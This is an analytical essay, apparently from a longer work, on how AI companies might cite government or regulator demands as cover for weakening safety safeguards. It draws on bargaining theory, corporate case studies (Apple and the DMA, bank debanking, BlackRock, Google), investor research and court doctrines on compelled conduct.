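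Blaming the IMF may not work. In *The Scapegoating Hypothesis Revisited*, Abouharb, Reinsberg and Heinkelmann-Wild (2026) report a survey experiment they ran in Pakistan in June 2023, which they considered a typical setting for scapegoating. They tested whether the government could shift responsibility to the IMF by blaming it, or by keeping quiet and hoping that others would. Neither strategy shifted responsibility. This agrees with Miller and Reeves's finding that American executives gained nothing by deflecting blame.

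An excuse can help a leader even when it doesn't reduce the blame he gets. Lacalle needed legislators to vote for his measures, and they did so while denouncing him. Likewise, an excuse could lead people to let an AI company weaken a safeguard even if they blame it just as much.

### A worked example with an AI company

An AI company's leadership also bargains at two tables. It might negotiate at Level I with a government department that wants to buy the company's models. Its ratifiers at Level II are the company's board, staff, investors, customers and the public. They can make a deal fail by voting it down, resigning, selling their shares or taking their business elsewhere.

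Suppose the strength of the company's safeguards is now 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The government will sign a contract if it is 6 or lower. The leadership would like 3, because safeguards are expensive and slow its products down. The ratifiers want strong safeguards, but they also want the contract.

If the ratifiers know the government's real limit, they can reject a weak deal and send the leadership back to get 6. Suppose they consider the delay and the risk of annoying the customer as bad as losing two points of safeguards. They will then accept 4, because gaining two more points is not worth the trouble, but they will reject 3. In the honest outcome, therefore, the leadership proposes 4, the lowest score that will pass, and the government happily agrees.

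Now suppose the leadership tells the ratifiers that the government insists on 3. If they believe it, they see no point in reopening the talks, so they compare 3 with having no contract. If they would rather have the contract with safeguards at 3 than lose it, they accept, and the outcome is 3. The safeguards have lost five points, for different reasons:

| Fall in the score | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
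| From 8 to 6 | 2 | The government would not sign for more |
| From 6 to 4 | 2 | The leadership wanted it, and informed ratifiers would have consented |
| From 4 to 3 | 1 | The leadership exaggerated the government's demand |

If the company announces that the government made it lower its safeguards to 3, it presents the whole five-point drop as forced, when the government's terms account for only two points. Even those two points were not forced, since the company could have gone without the contract.

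The exaggeration gained the leadership only one point, but it also hid the leadership's responsibility for two others. Publishing the text of the demand would therefore restore only one point, because informed ratifiers would still accept 4. To keep the safeguards at 6, ratifiers would also have to be more willing to send the leadership back to the talks. For example, if they considered reopening the talks only as bad as losing half a point, they would reject anything below 5.5.

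Exaggerating is also risky for the leadership. If the ratifiers prefer no contract to safeguards at 3, the leadership would lose a deal it could have had at 4. It could return a week later and say the government had softened its position, but the ratifiers might wonder why the government had changed its mind so quickly.

Ratifiers who cannot see the negotiations need another way to judge such a claim. *IMF as Signal* (Jeong, 2025) analyses a similar problem with a mathematical model. A government wants the opposition to share the cost of reform during an economic crisis, but only the government knows how severe the crisis is, and its word alone proves nothing. The government can also call in the IMF, which imposes extra costs on both of them. In the model, these costs shrink as the crisis gets worse, because the Fund's money becomes more valuable. The government therefore calls in the Fund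 only when the crisis is bad enough, so the opposition can infer from the decision that the crisis is severe.

Let *g* and *o* measure how costly the Fund's involvement is to the government and the opposition. Jeong's model gives the probability that the government calls in the Fund as

1 / (2*g* + *o*).

With *g* = 1 and *o* = 2, this is one quarter, so the government calls in the Fund only in the worst quarter of crises. The signal works only if 2*g* + *o* is greater than 1. If the drawbacks of calling in the Fund were smaller than that, the government would do it whatever the state of the economy, and the opposition would learn nothing. Jeong also compared answers to the Gallup World Poll from just before and just after governments announced IMF programmes. After the announcements, people thought worse of the economy but had more confidence in the government's leadership.

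By the same reasoning, an AI company's statement that a government insists on weaker safeguards is weak evidence, because it is easy to make. Ratifiers have more reason to believe a company that first suspends the contract or challenges the demand in court, because leaders who privately wanted the change would be less willing to accept the burden of either step.

### Using a commitment to resist a government

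A company can also use its ratifiers and its commitments as an excuse with the government. Suppose now the leadership wants to keep the safeguards at 7, and the government asks for 3 but would still sign at 6. The leadership might reply that it has publicly promised certain safeguards, and that its researchers would resign and its customers leave if the safeguards fell below 6. If the government believes this, it will settle for 6. Without the promise, the company might have had to give up more.

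A company gains from having its hands tied only if the government believes that they are, and the government can read the company's safety framework. If the chief executive can change the framework, the government will ask for a change. Anthropic's executives can more credibly say that they can't agree to a change during a meeting, because the board has to approve it. Even then, the government may expect the board to follow the executives' advice. Rules that make a framework harder to change therefore improve a company's position with governments as well as reassuring the public.

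Putnam added that a negotiator should try to convince the other side that the proposed deal will pass, but that a slightly worse one will not. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent a senator to see Schmidt and later discussed his own political problems with Schmidt at length. He persuaded Schmidt that lifting oil price controls immediately was impossible but that doing it by 1981 was feasible. An AI company could similarly tell a government which restrictions it can drop and which it cannot. A simple rule, such as no use in autonomous weapons, will be easier to defend than a general promise to be careful, because everyone can see when the company has broken it.

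A firm commitment can also prevent a deal. If the company has promised to stay at 7 and the government will not go above 6, they cannot agree. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand to allow any lawful use led to this kind of deadlock. For people who care about the safeguard, that may be better than an agreement, because the commitment keeps the safeguard in place, although the company loses the business.

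A company will struggle to keep blaming outside pressure when it weakens its commitments while also citing those commitments to refuse outside demands. Once it has told its staff that pressure left it no choice, other governments know that it gives way to pressure. They will be less inclined to believe it the next time it says a commitment prevents it from conceding.

### Where the comparison breaks down

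Most of an AI company's ratifiers have no formal vote. The US Senate can reject a treaty before it takes effect, but a company's staff and customers often learn about a contract after the company has signed it, if they learn about it at all. They cannot make the leadership renegotiate and can only resign, complain or leave, so the lower limit of 4 in the example depends on the leadership's guess about how many of them would do so. If the staff have few other jobs to go to, the leadership may guess that it can go below 4. The board may have a vote, but it relies on the leadership for much of what it knows about the talks.

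The ratifiers also disagree with each other. Investors may be content with safeguards at 3 when researchers want 8. Putnam pointed out that divisions at home can make agreement easier, because a leader can look for a majority among several groups. A company's leadership has even more freedom, since no rule sets how many of its ratifiers it must satisfy. It may decide that it can do without some researchers but not without its largest investor.

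The other main difference is that a government can punish a company for refusing. In the simplest version of Putnam's game, each side compares a deal with no deal, which often means things stay as they are. Countries do retaliate against each other, but none of Germany's partners at Bonn had legal authority over Germany. A government can investigate a company, cancel its other contracts or change the law that applies to it, so a company that turns down a contract may lose far more than that contract.

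Such threats change the worked example even if everyone is honest. Suppose the ratifiers fear that reopening the talks would provoke the government, so they now consider reopening as bad as losing four points, rather than two as before. They will accept any score of 2 or more, although they know that the government would sign at 6. The leadership can then get its 3 without exaggerating the demand, because the ratifiers are too afraid of the government to insist on a better deal.

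Threats can also increase resistance. Putnam noted that foreign pressure sometimes causes a backlash at home, particularly when people see the foreigners as adversaries, although he thought it worked more often than it backfired. Employees who regard a government's threat as bullying may become less willing to accept a weaker safeguard, which would give their leaders a stronger case for refusing.

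## Companies that named a regulator as the reason

The evidence so far comes mostly from governments and laboratories. Large companies have also named a law or an official as the reason for a decision that disappointed customers or staff. Four recent cases have enough of a public record to compare what the company did with what the authorities required. None concerns an AI safety commitment, and in the first, Apple withheld products but did not weaken a promise. But all four companies had to explain an unwelcome change, and in two cases a regulator gave its own account of who was responsible.

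### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

Apple withheld new iPhone features from users in the European Union three years in a row. In 2024 it held back Apple Intelligence, its first set of generative AI tools, which reached EU iPhones in April 2025. In 2025 it held back Live Translation, which translates conversations through AirPods. In June 2026 it held back Siri AI, an assistant that can act inside other apps.

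Each time, Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law that requires the largest technology platforms to let rivals compete on equal terms. According to The Verge's *EU competition chief isn’t happy with Apple’s AI snub*, Apple first cited "regulatory uncertainties". Its later explanations were much firmer. In *The Digital Markets Act’s impacts on EU users* (2025), Apple told customers that the European Commission considered it illegal to give them the delayed features before other companies' products had them. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed regulators for an "extreme interpretation" of the law and for refusing every solution Apple had proposed.

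The Commission reads the DMA as a serious constraint. It holds that Apple must give rival assistants the same underlying iPhone capabilities as Siri if the user consents, according to MacRumors' *Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU Over Siri AI Launch* (2026). Apple could therefore lawfully launch Siri AI and open those capabilities to rivals, or keep Siri AI off the iPhone. The Commission refused to let Apple launch at once and open the capabilities over 18 months, using software called a Trusted System Agent to stand between rival assistants and the user's data.

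European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the Digital Markets Act (DMA) stops the company from introducing new products. He described the 18-month plan as a request for an exemption and compared the Commission to a police officer who won't excuse a driver from the speed limit (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*).

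The two accounts are compatible. The law kept Apple from launching Siri AI on the terms it wanted, but Apple could have launched it by opening up the iPhone as the Commission required, and chose to withhold it instead.

Apple had reasonable grounds for that choice. An assistant that can read messages, buy things and operate other apps is dangerous if somebody hijacks it, and Apple pointed out that researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Launching in defiance of the Commission would have been reckless, since the EU can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*. In *Apple’s new DMA criticism, EU-only feature delays, and what’s next*, Barczentewicz judged Apple's main complaint valid and accused the DMA's enforcers of ignoring, or even welcoming, the damage to Apple's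 products.

Apple also announced that EU users would get Siri AI on Macs, where the Commission has not imposed the same duties. This fits Apple's explanation well, because the feature is missing where the rule applies. It also counts against the suggestion in mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) that the DMA was a pretext and that Apple had probably not finished the assistant, since an unfinished assistant would not have been ready for Macs either.

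Apple seems to have had more room to comply than it admitted. A European Commission official told the Financial Times that Apple had offered little beyond the general concept of a Trusted System Agent and had focused on getting permission to delay. The official contrasted this with Google, whose changes to Android had led the Commission to open a formal consultation on how Google could comply. mobiFlip added that Google offers its Gemini assistant in the EU, though in some cases without certain extras. However, Markeviciute (2026) wrote in a Euronews comment piece that a growing number of technology companies delay or withhold features in the EU.

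In 2025 Apple had also said that it must meet almost every request from other companies for access to its technology. Crofts (2026), in *Apple tells EU Commission it can’t get iPhone interoperability*, reported that by August 2026 Apple had turned down many requests, including one from the Commission's own IT team. Apple said it refused because the requests fell outside the Commission's March 2025 order or would have required it to build something new.

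Live Translation is the most awkward episode for Apple. In September 2025 the company said it could not lawfully release the feature before other companies' products had it. In November it announced a release for the following month, although the DMA had not changed. Tsai (2025), in *AirPods Live Translation Expands to the EU*, noticed that Apple had said nothing about opening the feature to other makers' earphones or apps. The release notes for the test version did not mention it either, according to Pixel Envy's *Michael Tsai Asks a Good Question About Live Translation in the E.U*. Tsai considered several explanations. Apple might have opened the feature quietly, fixed a privacy flaw, or finished the work late. The Commission might have given way, or Apple might have invented the conflict to turn people against the law.

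Siri AI was still absent from EU iPhones in early November 2026. According to *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026), the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman regards the delay as an attempt to put pressure on the Commission. If he is right, Apple was using its customers' disappointment as leverage against the regulator. Officials did receive hundreds of emails accusing Brussels of denying Europeans the new technology.

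The DMA explains why Apple could not launch Siri AI on the iPhone without opening the phone to rival assistants, but not why Apple chose to withhold Siri AI rather than open up. Apple had security reasons for that choice, but also commercial ones, because it profits from limiting rival assistants' access.

### Banks and reputation risk

American banks have been accused of "debanking", which Knight and Doerr (2025) describe as closing or refusing accounts because of a customer's politics or involvement in a lawful but disfavoured industry. In response, banks have named their supervisors as the reason. Examiners used to assess reputation risk, the danger that bad publicity will harm a bank, so they could criticise a bank for serving a customer who had broken no law.

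Pressure of this kind is hard to verify. No statute required banks to avoid coal mines or gun makers, an examiner's disapproval can be vague, and banks are restricted in publishing what examiners tell them. Whether a bank closed an account under real pressure or on its own initiative, it can therefore blame its examiners and cite the restriction to explain why it offers no proof.

In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to find banks with policies that "require, encourage or otherwise influence" debanking, as Cooley's *OCC Releases Initial Findings From Debanking Review* explains. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks, published preliminary findings that December. It had asked for information from the nine largest banks it supervises, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citibank (OCC, 2025).

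The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency found that the large banks it reviewed had restricted services to nine sectors between 2020 and 2023, often because of how serving them might look. Most restricted finance for coal and for Arctic oil and gas, and several did so for firearms. One bank singled out sectors under heavy "media, activist, or political scrutiny". Another restricted activities that were legal but contrary to its values. The Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, wrote in a post quoted by Bankless that the largest banks should not use their charters or market power to set public policy.

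On this account, the banks were largely responsible. The evidence is strongest for the environmental restrictions, which matched the banks' own public reports. A bank that advertised its refusal to finance Arctic drilling as part of an "ambitious" climate campaign can't credibly claim later that a supervisor forced it to refuse.

The OCC's other findings are less conclusive. "Reputation risk" was the supervisors' own term, so we can't tell whether a bank that used it in a policy feared bad press or its examiners. The OCC quoted the banks' documents at length but didn't quote any of its own examiners' past instructions to them. It also counted a requirement for extra approval as a restriction, so we can't tell from its findings how many customers lost accounts. For restrictions involving digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, the banks often gave financial crime as their reason, and they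 have extensive legal duties concerning financial crime.

The OCC's other actions partly support the banks. In October 2025 it and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, proposed a rule that would stop their staff from penalising a bank over reputation risk, or encouraging it to close an account because of the customer's political views. The agencies would have little reason to forbid this if they thought no supervisor had done it or would be tempted to. The OCC was also carrying out an order from a president who had already decided that debanking was a problem, and it was judging a period when other people ran the agency.

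The banks' behaviour since the old pressure ended is hard to interpret, because the government now pushes them in the opposite direction. The OCC considers debanking when it decides on licences and rates banks' service to their communities, and it has threatened to refer unlawful cases to the Attorney General. A bank that takes gun makers back as customers may be doing so because its old supervisors no longer discourage it or because it fears its new ones. Most of this case is therefore unresolved, although the banks appear to have chosen the climate restrictions themselves.

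### BlackRock and the net-zero alliances

BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, cited officials when it left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in January 2025. Members had publicly committed to reach net-zero emissions across their investments by 2050 or sooner. The group then had more than 325 signatories managing $57.5 trillion, according to Downes, in *‘No surprise’ as BlackRock leaves net-zero initiative NZAM*. Six of the largest US banks had left a similar alliance for banks within the previous month.

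BlackRock told clients in a letter that its memberships had "caused confusion" about its practices and "subjected us to legal inquiries from various public officials". It presented its departure as the result of a routine review.

The inquiries were real. In February 2024 the Montana Department of Justice (2024) wrote to BlackRock's directors about possible conflicts between the company's commitments to environmental groups and its duties to its clients, and asked how the independent directors dealt with them. Eleven states, led by Texas, later sued, accusing BlackRock and its two main competitors, Vanguard and State Street, of using climate investor groups to manipulate coal markets and drive up energy costs. According to ESG Today's *BlackRock Exits Net Zero Coalition*, the states cited membership of the managers' alliance as evidence.

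A letter of questions or an undecided lawsuit doesn't oblige a company to leave an alliance. BlackRock's lawyers could still have had good reason to recommend leaving, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a company accused of making one is safer if it stops attending the meetings. BlackRock named the inquiries as a cause of its departure but never said they had left it no choice.

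BlackRock's competitors show that it had some choice. State Street, a defendant in the same lawsuit, was still a member when BlackRock left, ESG Dive reported, so a company under this pressure could stay. Vanguard had left in 2022 and the states sued it anyway, so leaving did not guarantee protection. The comparison is imperfect because BlackRock was the largest of the three and had often been the main target of Republican politicians who oppose climate-conscious investing.

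BlackRock also told clients that taking part had never affected how it managed their portfolios and that leaving would not either, according to Reuters. If that is true, the company gave up a public statement and no actual practice. This makes the departure less serious, but it raises the question of what the membership had been worth. Even a modest legal risk is reason enough to drop a commitment that changes nothing.

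Legal pressure very probably influenced BlackRock's decision to leave, but the company was free to stay. The banks' departures are harder to judge. They came after Republicans had won the presidency and both houses of Congress but before the new administration took office, so the banks may have been anticipating demands as well as responding to existing ones. The pressure has continued since then. In its December 2025 findings, the OCC counted the banks' climate restrictions among their faults, so a bank that regretted leaving would have little reason to rejoin.

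### Google's hiring targets

On February 5, 2025, Google told employees it would no longer set targets for hiring people from underrepresented groups. In 2020, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had set a goal of having 30% more leaders from those groups by 2025. About 96% of Google's US leaders were white or Asian when he set the goal, according to the Irish Examiner's *Google scraps diversity-based hiring targets*.

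The Verge's *Google tells employees why it's ending DEI hiring goals* reported that Google was ending the targets because it was a federal contractor and because of recent court decisions and executive orders. The memo was less clear about the reason. In it, Fiona Cicconi, Google's chief people officer, attributed the end of the targets to a yearly review of the company's programmes (HR Grapevine, 2025). She then wrote that, because Google was a federal contractor, its teams were "also evaluating changes" required to comply with the decisions and orders (quoted in MediaPost).

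Because of the word "also", a strict reading of the memo is that legal compliance is the reason for possible further changes, and the company's own review is the reason for dropping the targets. Few employees will have read it so strictly, and a journalist who had the full text did not. A company can therefore get much of the benefit of an excuse by mentioning a legal demand alongside its own decision, without saying that one caused the other.

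President Trump's order of January 2025 made contractors certify that they operated no diversity programmes that violated anti-discrimination law. It did not list the programmes that did so or mention aspirational hiring targets. A contractor that certified falsely could be sued under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses. Because the rule was so vague and the penalty so large, a lawyer advising Google could sensibly have recommended doing more than the order clearly required, starting with dropping numerical targets, which would be the easiest part of a diversity programme for an opponent to attack.

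The order doesn't explain everything Google did. Google removed a sentence about its commitment to diversity from its annual report to investors and considered whether to stop publishing its yearly diversity figures, according to *Google Halts Its Diversity and Inclusion Hiring Goals* (Jackson, 2025). A company can certify that it doesn't discriminate and still publish statistics about its staff. But Google kept its employee resource groups, which suggests that it wasn't using the order to end all its diversity work.

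It's also unclear how long the targets would have lasted anyway. The leadership goal was due to end in 2025. Buildremote's *Google Continues Its DEI Rollback (A Multi-Year Process)* dates the retreat to 2023, when Google cut diversity staff, but Google laid off thousands of people across the company that year, so the cuts are weak evidence of a retreat from diversity in particular. The targets had not obviously failed either, since the Black share of Google's US hires rose from 5.5% to 9.4% between 2019 and 2021, and the Latino share from 6.6% to 9.0%.

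Federal officials wanted companies to drop such targets, so they had little reason to correct any impression that the order had required Google to do so. In the Apple dispute, the Commission did have a reason to correct the company, because customers were blaming the Commission for a missing product. An official's silence is therefore weak evidence that a company has told the truth. The same administration is still in office, so we can't yet tell whether Google would restore the targets under a different one. This case is also mixed, because Google itself said it ended the targets as a result of its review, but the order may have required some of the changes it was still considering.

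### How investors treat managers' excuses

Four cases are too few to show how often companies blame outsiders or how often the tactic works. Accounting researchers have better data, because listed companies regularly explain their results to investors. After a bad quarter, a manager can blame the company's own decisions or something external, such as the economy.

Chen (2012) found that managers, in what they told analysts and investors, credited good results to internal factors and blamed bad ones on external factors. Gong, Hao and Wang, in *Are performance explanations credible or strategic?*, studied a large sample of annual reports and found that managers of poorly performing companies tended to blame external factors. They also used a prediction model to divide these explanations into a credible part, which reflected real misfortunes, and a strategic part, which consisted of excuses.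 Both parts were larger in companies that performed worse.

Investors try to distinguish plausible excuses from implausible ones. Kimbrough and Wang (2014), in *Are Seemingly Self-Serving Attributions in Earnings Press Releases Plausible?*, compared how share prices reacted when companies blamed external causes for disappointing earnings. A company's share price fell less when more of its industry peers had reported bad news, and when its earnings usually moved with those of its industry and the wider market. If a steelmaker blames weak demand for steel while its competitors report record profits, for example, the excuse will do little to limit the fall in its share price.

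Kimbrough advised managers to provide details that investors can verify, according to the Smith School of Business (2014). That advice helps a company more if its explanation is true. Likewise, a company that was legally required to act will usually benefit from quoting the provision that required it, unless the law demands secrecy.

Other results suggest that investors are too trusting. Zhou (2014), in *The Blame Game*, found that they underreact to bad news when managers blame external factors. A related study of earnings calls, *Executives Blaming External Factors and Market Reactions*, counted the sentences in which executives blamed the economy or their industry. A higher count predicted disappointing earnings, analyst downgrades, and lower share returns over the following quarters, without a later recovery in returns. The excuses seem to have delayed the market's reaction to problems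 that were partly the company's own. They also weakened the link between an executive's results and the risk of losing the job.

Kim (2011), in *Self-serving attribution bias and CEO turnover*, found nearly the opposite about dismissals. Chief executives who credited themselves for success and blamed luck or the economy for failure in interviews on the television channel CNBC were more likely to lose their jobs, especially at companies with stronger governance. Zhou counted blame for bad results, while Kim also counted boasting about good ones, which may annoy a board more. Kim's finding about governance still suggests that excuses work better on weak boards than on strong ones.

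These studies have the same limit as Miller and Reeves's experiments on crises, because managers rarely choose bad results. Investors also get figures for every competitor each quarter, whereas employees who want to know whether a regulator forced their company to drop a safeguard have far fewer comparisons and may lose interest before the evidence arrives.

### Signs that a change went beyond the demand

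None of the four cases looks forced from beginning to end. The table compares them on four points that an outsider can often check.

| Case | Was the change wider than the demand? | Did peers act differently? | Did officials dispute the excuse? | What happened when the pressure changed? | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple in the EU | Partly: the law barred launching Siri AI alone, but not launching it | Google worked with the Commission, though other companies also withheld features | Yes, in detail | Live Translation arrived although the law was the same | Mixed |
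| Banks and disfavoured sectors | Yes for climate policies; otherwise unclear, as supervision is confidential | Banks restricted different sectors | Yes, but the OCC did not publish its own past instructions | The pressure reversed direction | Unresolved, except that climate restrictions look chosen |
| BlackRock and net zero | Yes: the officials' questions and lawsuit did not oblige it to leave | State Street stayed and Vanguard had left earlier | No known dispute | It has not lifted | Mixed |
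| Google's hiring targets | Probably, though the order was vague | Meta and Amazon also cut diversity programmes | No known dispute | It has not lifted | Mixed |

The most useful sign that a company is using a regulator as cover is still a change that goes further than the rule requires. This was hard to measure in these cases because the order to Google was vague and the banks' supervision was confidential. When a rule is unclear, the best evidence is a change that reduces no legal risk, such as no longer publishing harmless statistics.

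Differences between peers are also good evidence of whether a regulator forced a change, and investors already use similar comparisons. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an employee thinks it equally likely that a regulator forced a change and that the company chose it. Suppose also that peers under the same rule act differently in 20% of forced cases and 60% of chosen ones. If the employee learns that peers did act differently, the probability that the change was forced falls from 50% to 25%. Such differences are less informative when the peers face different risks, as BlackRock and State Street may have. Peers that all act alike also prove little, because companies can copy each other even when no law requires it.

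A regulator's denial deserves less weight, since regulators avoid blame too. If regulators denied responsibility in 70% of cases where they had forced a company's decision and 90% of cases where the company had chosen freely, a denial would lower the same employee's estimate only from 50% to about 44%. The reasons a regulator gives are more informative than the denial. Regnier's general statement that nothing in the DMA prohibits new products largely failed to answer Apple's complaint. The Commission official's claim that Apple had never explained how its proposed software would work was specific enough for Apple to refute by publishing the proposal.

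The last sign that a company used outside pressure as cover is that it doesn't reverse the change once the pressure lifts. This sign can take years to appear, and it can mislead, because the company may have dismissed the staff who ran an abandoned programme or may expect the pressure to return. A company can reveal just as much by saying that the law prevents it from doing something and then doing it under the same law, as Apple did with Live Translation. It then owes the public an explanation of what changed.

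## How courts separate forced conduct from chosen conduct

When a defendant says that a government made it act as it did, a court has to rule on whether that account is right. Nobody had that job in the disputes over Apple, the banks, BlackRock and Google. Judges in the United States and Europe have heard this excuse from vitamin makers, match manufacturers, a helicopter builder and a detention company. They were deciding who was legally liable, not who deserved blame, but the factual questions they asked apply equally well to an AI company that weakens a safety commitment.

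### Orders from a foreign government

In 2005, American buyers of vitamin C sued four Chinese manufacturers for fixing prices. The manufacturers generally admitted this but said that Chinese law required it. American courts call this defence foreign sovereign compulsion and interpret it narrowly. According to the appeal judges in *In re Vitamin C Antitrust Litigation* (FindLaw), a company must show that a foreign government ordered the conduct and that refusing carried a significant risk of substantial penalties. Some courts also expect the company to have made every effort to obey American law, because it is best placed to ask its own government for an exemption.

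In 1970 a federal court in Delaware accepted government compulsion as a defence in a case where Venezuela's oil ministry supervised sales closely and could suspend a company's right to ship oil. The defence is not available to a company that asked the government for special treatment. In 1927 the Supreme Court refused to excuse American banks that had persuaded Mexican officials to give them a monopoly over sisal, a plant fibre.

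The trial court in the vitamin C case rejected the defence. It found that the manufacturers had acted voluntarily, and that even if Chinese law compelled some of their conduct, it "assuredly did not compel all" of it. After a jury verdict in 2013, the court ordered the two companies that had not settled to pay about $148 million.

China's Ministry of Commerce had supported the manufacturers, insisting that they had been obeying Chinese law. This was the Chinese government's first official appearance in an American court. In 2016 an appeal court ruled for the manufacturers because it decided that it had to accept any reasonable explanation a foreign government gave of its own law. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision in June 2018. Courts owe such a statement "respectful consideration" but do not have to treat it as conclusive, according to SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products,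 Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*.

The Supreme Court listed five things to consider, and the appeal court applied them when the case came back.

| What to consider about a government's statement | What the appeal court found in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Clarity, thoroughness and support | Coherent, although the ministry sometimes described repealed rules as if they were still in force |
| Context and purpose | A reason for caution, since China wrote the statements for the lawsuit and had a written common interest agreement with the defendants |
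| Transparency of the legal system | Inconclusive, since an opaque system makes the ministry's help more useful but harder to check |
| Role and authority of the body making it | Strongly in its favour, since the ministry was China's highest authority on export trade |
| Consistency with earlier statements | Open to doubt, since China had told the World Trade Organization in 2002 that it "gave up export administration" of vitamin C |

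The manufacturers won again, by a 2–1 vote, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Chinese Pharmaceutical Companies* (2021). The majority relied on international comity, the respect that courts give to other countries' laws, rather than on a finding that China had coerced the manufacturers. It asked only whether Chinese law on its face made it impossible to obey both countries' laws, and decided that the severity of the penalties for refusing was largely irrelevant.

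The dissenting judge thought that the manufacturers had gone further than Chinese law required. Exporters needed an official seal on each contract, and by 2003 they could get one at any price of at least $3.35 per kilogram. An executive of one manufacturer testified that above this price, "they don't care". In June 2003 six manufacturers agreed on a minimum of $9.20, though all of them were quoting less within weeks. The dissenting judge thought that Chinese law could explain an agreement on $3.35 at most, that the manufacturers had chosen to set a higher minimum, and that they could have resigned from the committee that set prices. The majority answered that Chinese law required them to coordinate market prices as well as the minimum, and that resigning would not have released them.

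The dissenting judge's method is better suited to detecting when a company uses an outside demand as cover, because it separates the conduct the law required from the rest. The majority deferred partly because it worried about offending China, a concern that doesn't apply when a company explains itself to its own staff and customers.

The five considerations are also useful outside foreign law. Officials sometimes confirm a company's excuse, as China did, and they may do so because they wanted the result or want to protect the company. When an agency says it forced an AI company to drop a safeguard, its statement deserves more weight if the agency had the power to give such an order and has told other companies the same thing, and less if it first mentioned the order after the company's announcement drew criticism.

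### Room for a company's own decisions

European competition law distinguishes conduct that a government fully required from conduct it only partly required. The leading case began in 1989, when the British betting company Ladbroke complained to the European Commission about France and its ten main racing companies. The companies were the only bodies that French law allowed to run pooled betting on horse races, according to BAILII, a free archive of judgments. In *Commission of the European Communities and French Republic v Ladbroke Racing Ltd* (1997), the Court of Justice held that companies do not break the competition rules if national law requires their conduct or removes all possibility of competing. They can be liable if the law leaves them room to restrict competition by their own decisions.

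The Court applied this to Italian match manufacturers in *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003). A royal decree of 1923 had put the manufacturers into a consortium, the CIF, which alone could make and sell matches in Italy. The state fixed the price of matches, and a committee divided production among the members. After a German manufacturer complained that it was struggling to sell matches in Italy, the Italian competition authority sorted the CIF's conduct into what the law required, what the law merely made easier, and what the CIF did on its own initiative.

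The Court attached different consequences to them:

- If the law required the conduct, the authority cannot punish the companies for what they have already done.
- If the law only encouraged the conduct or made it easier, the authority can punish them, but should treat the law as a mitigating factor.
- Once the authority has made a final decision to set the law aside because it conflicts with European law, the companies can no longer use it as an excuse.

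The Court doubted the CIF's argument that fixed prices and production quotas left nothing to compete over. Italian law required the committee to share out production but did not tell it how. Four of its five members represented the manufacturers, and they could outvote the state official in the chair. The authority had also found that CIF members swapped quotas in ways the law did not provide for. The CIF had also agreed to buy matches from a large foreign competitor, Swedish Match, which in return did not sell directly in Italy. The Court left the final assessment to the Italian judges, but it clearly thought that a company could still make choices within a heavily regulated industry.

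An AI company could be in a similar position if a government required developers to agree on a common testing standard through a committee they controlled. If the developers chose a weaker standard than the one the company had already promised to follow, the company could say only that the law required a common standard, not that it required a weak one, even if an official had chaired the meeting.

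The CIF judgment also shows that an excuse can stop applying. A company may honestly say that a law prevents it from keeping a commitment. If a court later strikes down the law and the company does not restore the commitment, it is responsible for the missing safeguard from then on, though not for the original change.

### What a government contractor has to show

AI companies often supply governments, and American courts have separate rules for suppliers who say they did what the government ordered. The basic rule comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A contractor building dikes for the government on the Missouri River washed away about 95 acres of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable, because the government had the power to authorise the work and the contractor had stayed within its instructions.

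The Court set stricter conditions for military equipment in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the coast of Virginia but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the design was defective because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Court ruled that a manufacturer escapes liability for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

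1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The manufacturer warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Without the duty to warn, a manufacturer would have a reason to keep quiet about a danger, since it might lose the contract by warning and would lose nothing by staying silent. An AI company is in the same position when a government asks it to remove a safeguard. The company probably knows more than the government about how the model will behave afterwards. If it removes the safeguard without sharing what it knows, the government will have made the decision without that information.

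The Supreme Court also gave two examples of when the defence would fail. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can still add a safety feature that state law requires. If the government orders standard helicopters by model number, it has shown no particular interest in which way the hatches open. Likewise, a government does not demand any particular weakness in an AI company's standard model just by buying it. The company would need to point to a specification that ruled out the safeguard.

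The Boyle rule concerns injuries from defective products, and according to Louisiana State University's law school, it was an open question whether the rule covers suppliers outside the military. The comparison with AI contracts is therefore about Boyle's reasoning and is not a prediction of how a court would rule.

Two Supreme Court decisions in 2026 concerned contractors accused of going beyond their instructions or disobeying them. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.*, a soldier sued the contractor Fluor over a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The military required its contractors to hire Afghans where possible, and it had cleared the bomber for work despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. But it also required Fluor to escort him around the base, and the Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him properly. The Court let the lawsuit continue by six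 votes to three, because the government had "neither ordered nor authorized" the conduct at issue. The three dissenters objected that a jury could hardly judge Fluor's supervision without also judging the military's decision to let the bomber work on the base.

The dissenters had a point, since the government's policy did contribute to the danger. But a demand can create a risk without requiring a company to handle it badly. For example, a defence ministry might require an AI company to let its model work with classified files. The model would then be more dangerous if it misbehaved, but the demand would not require the company to stop monitoring the model.

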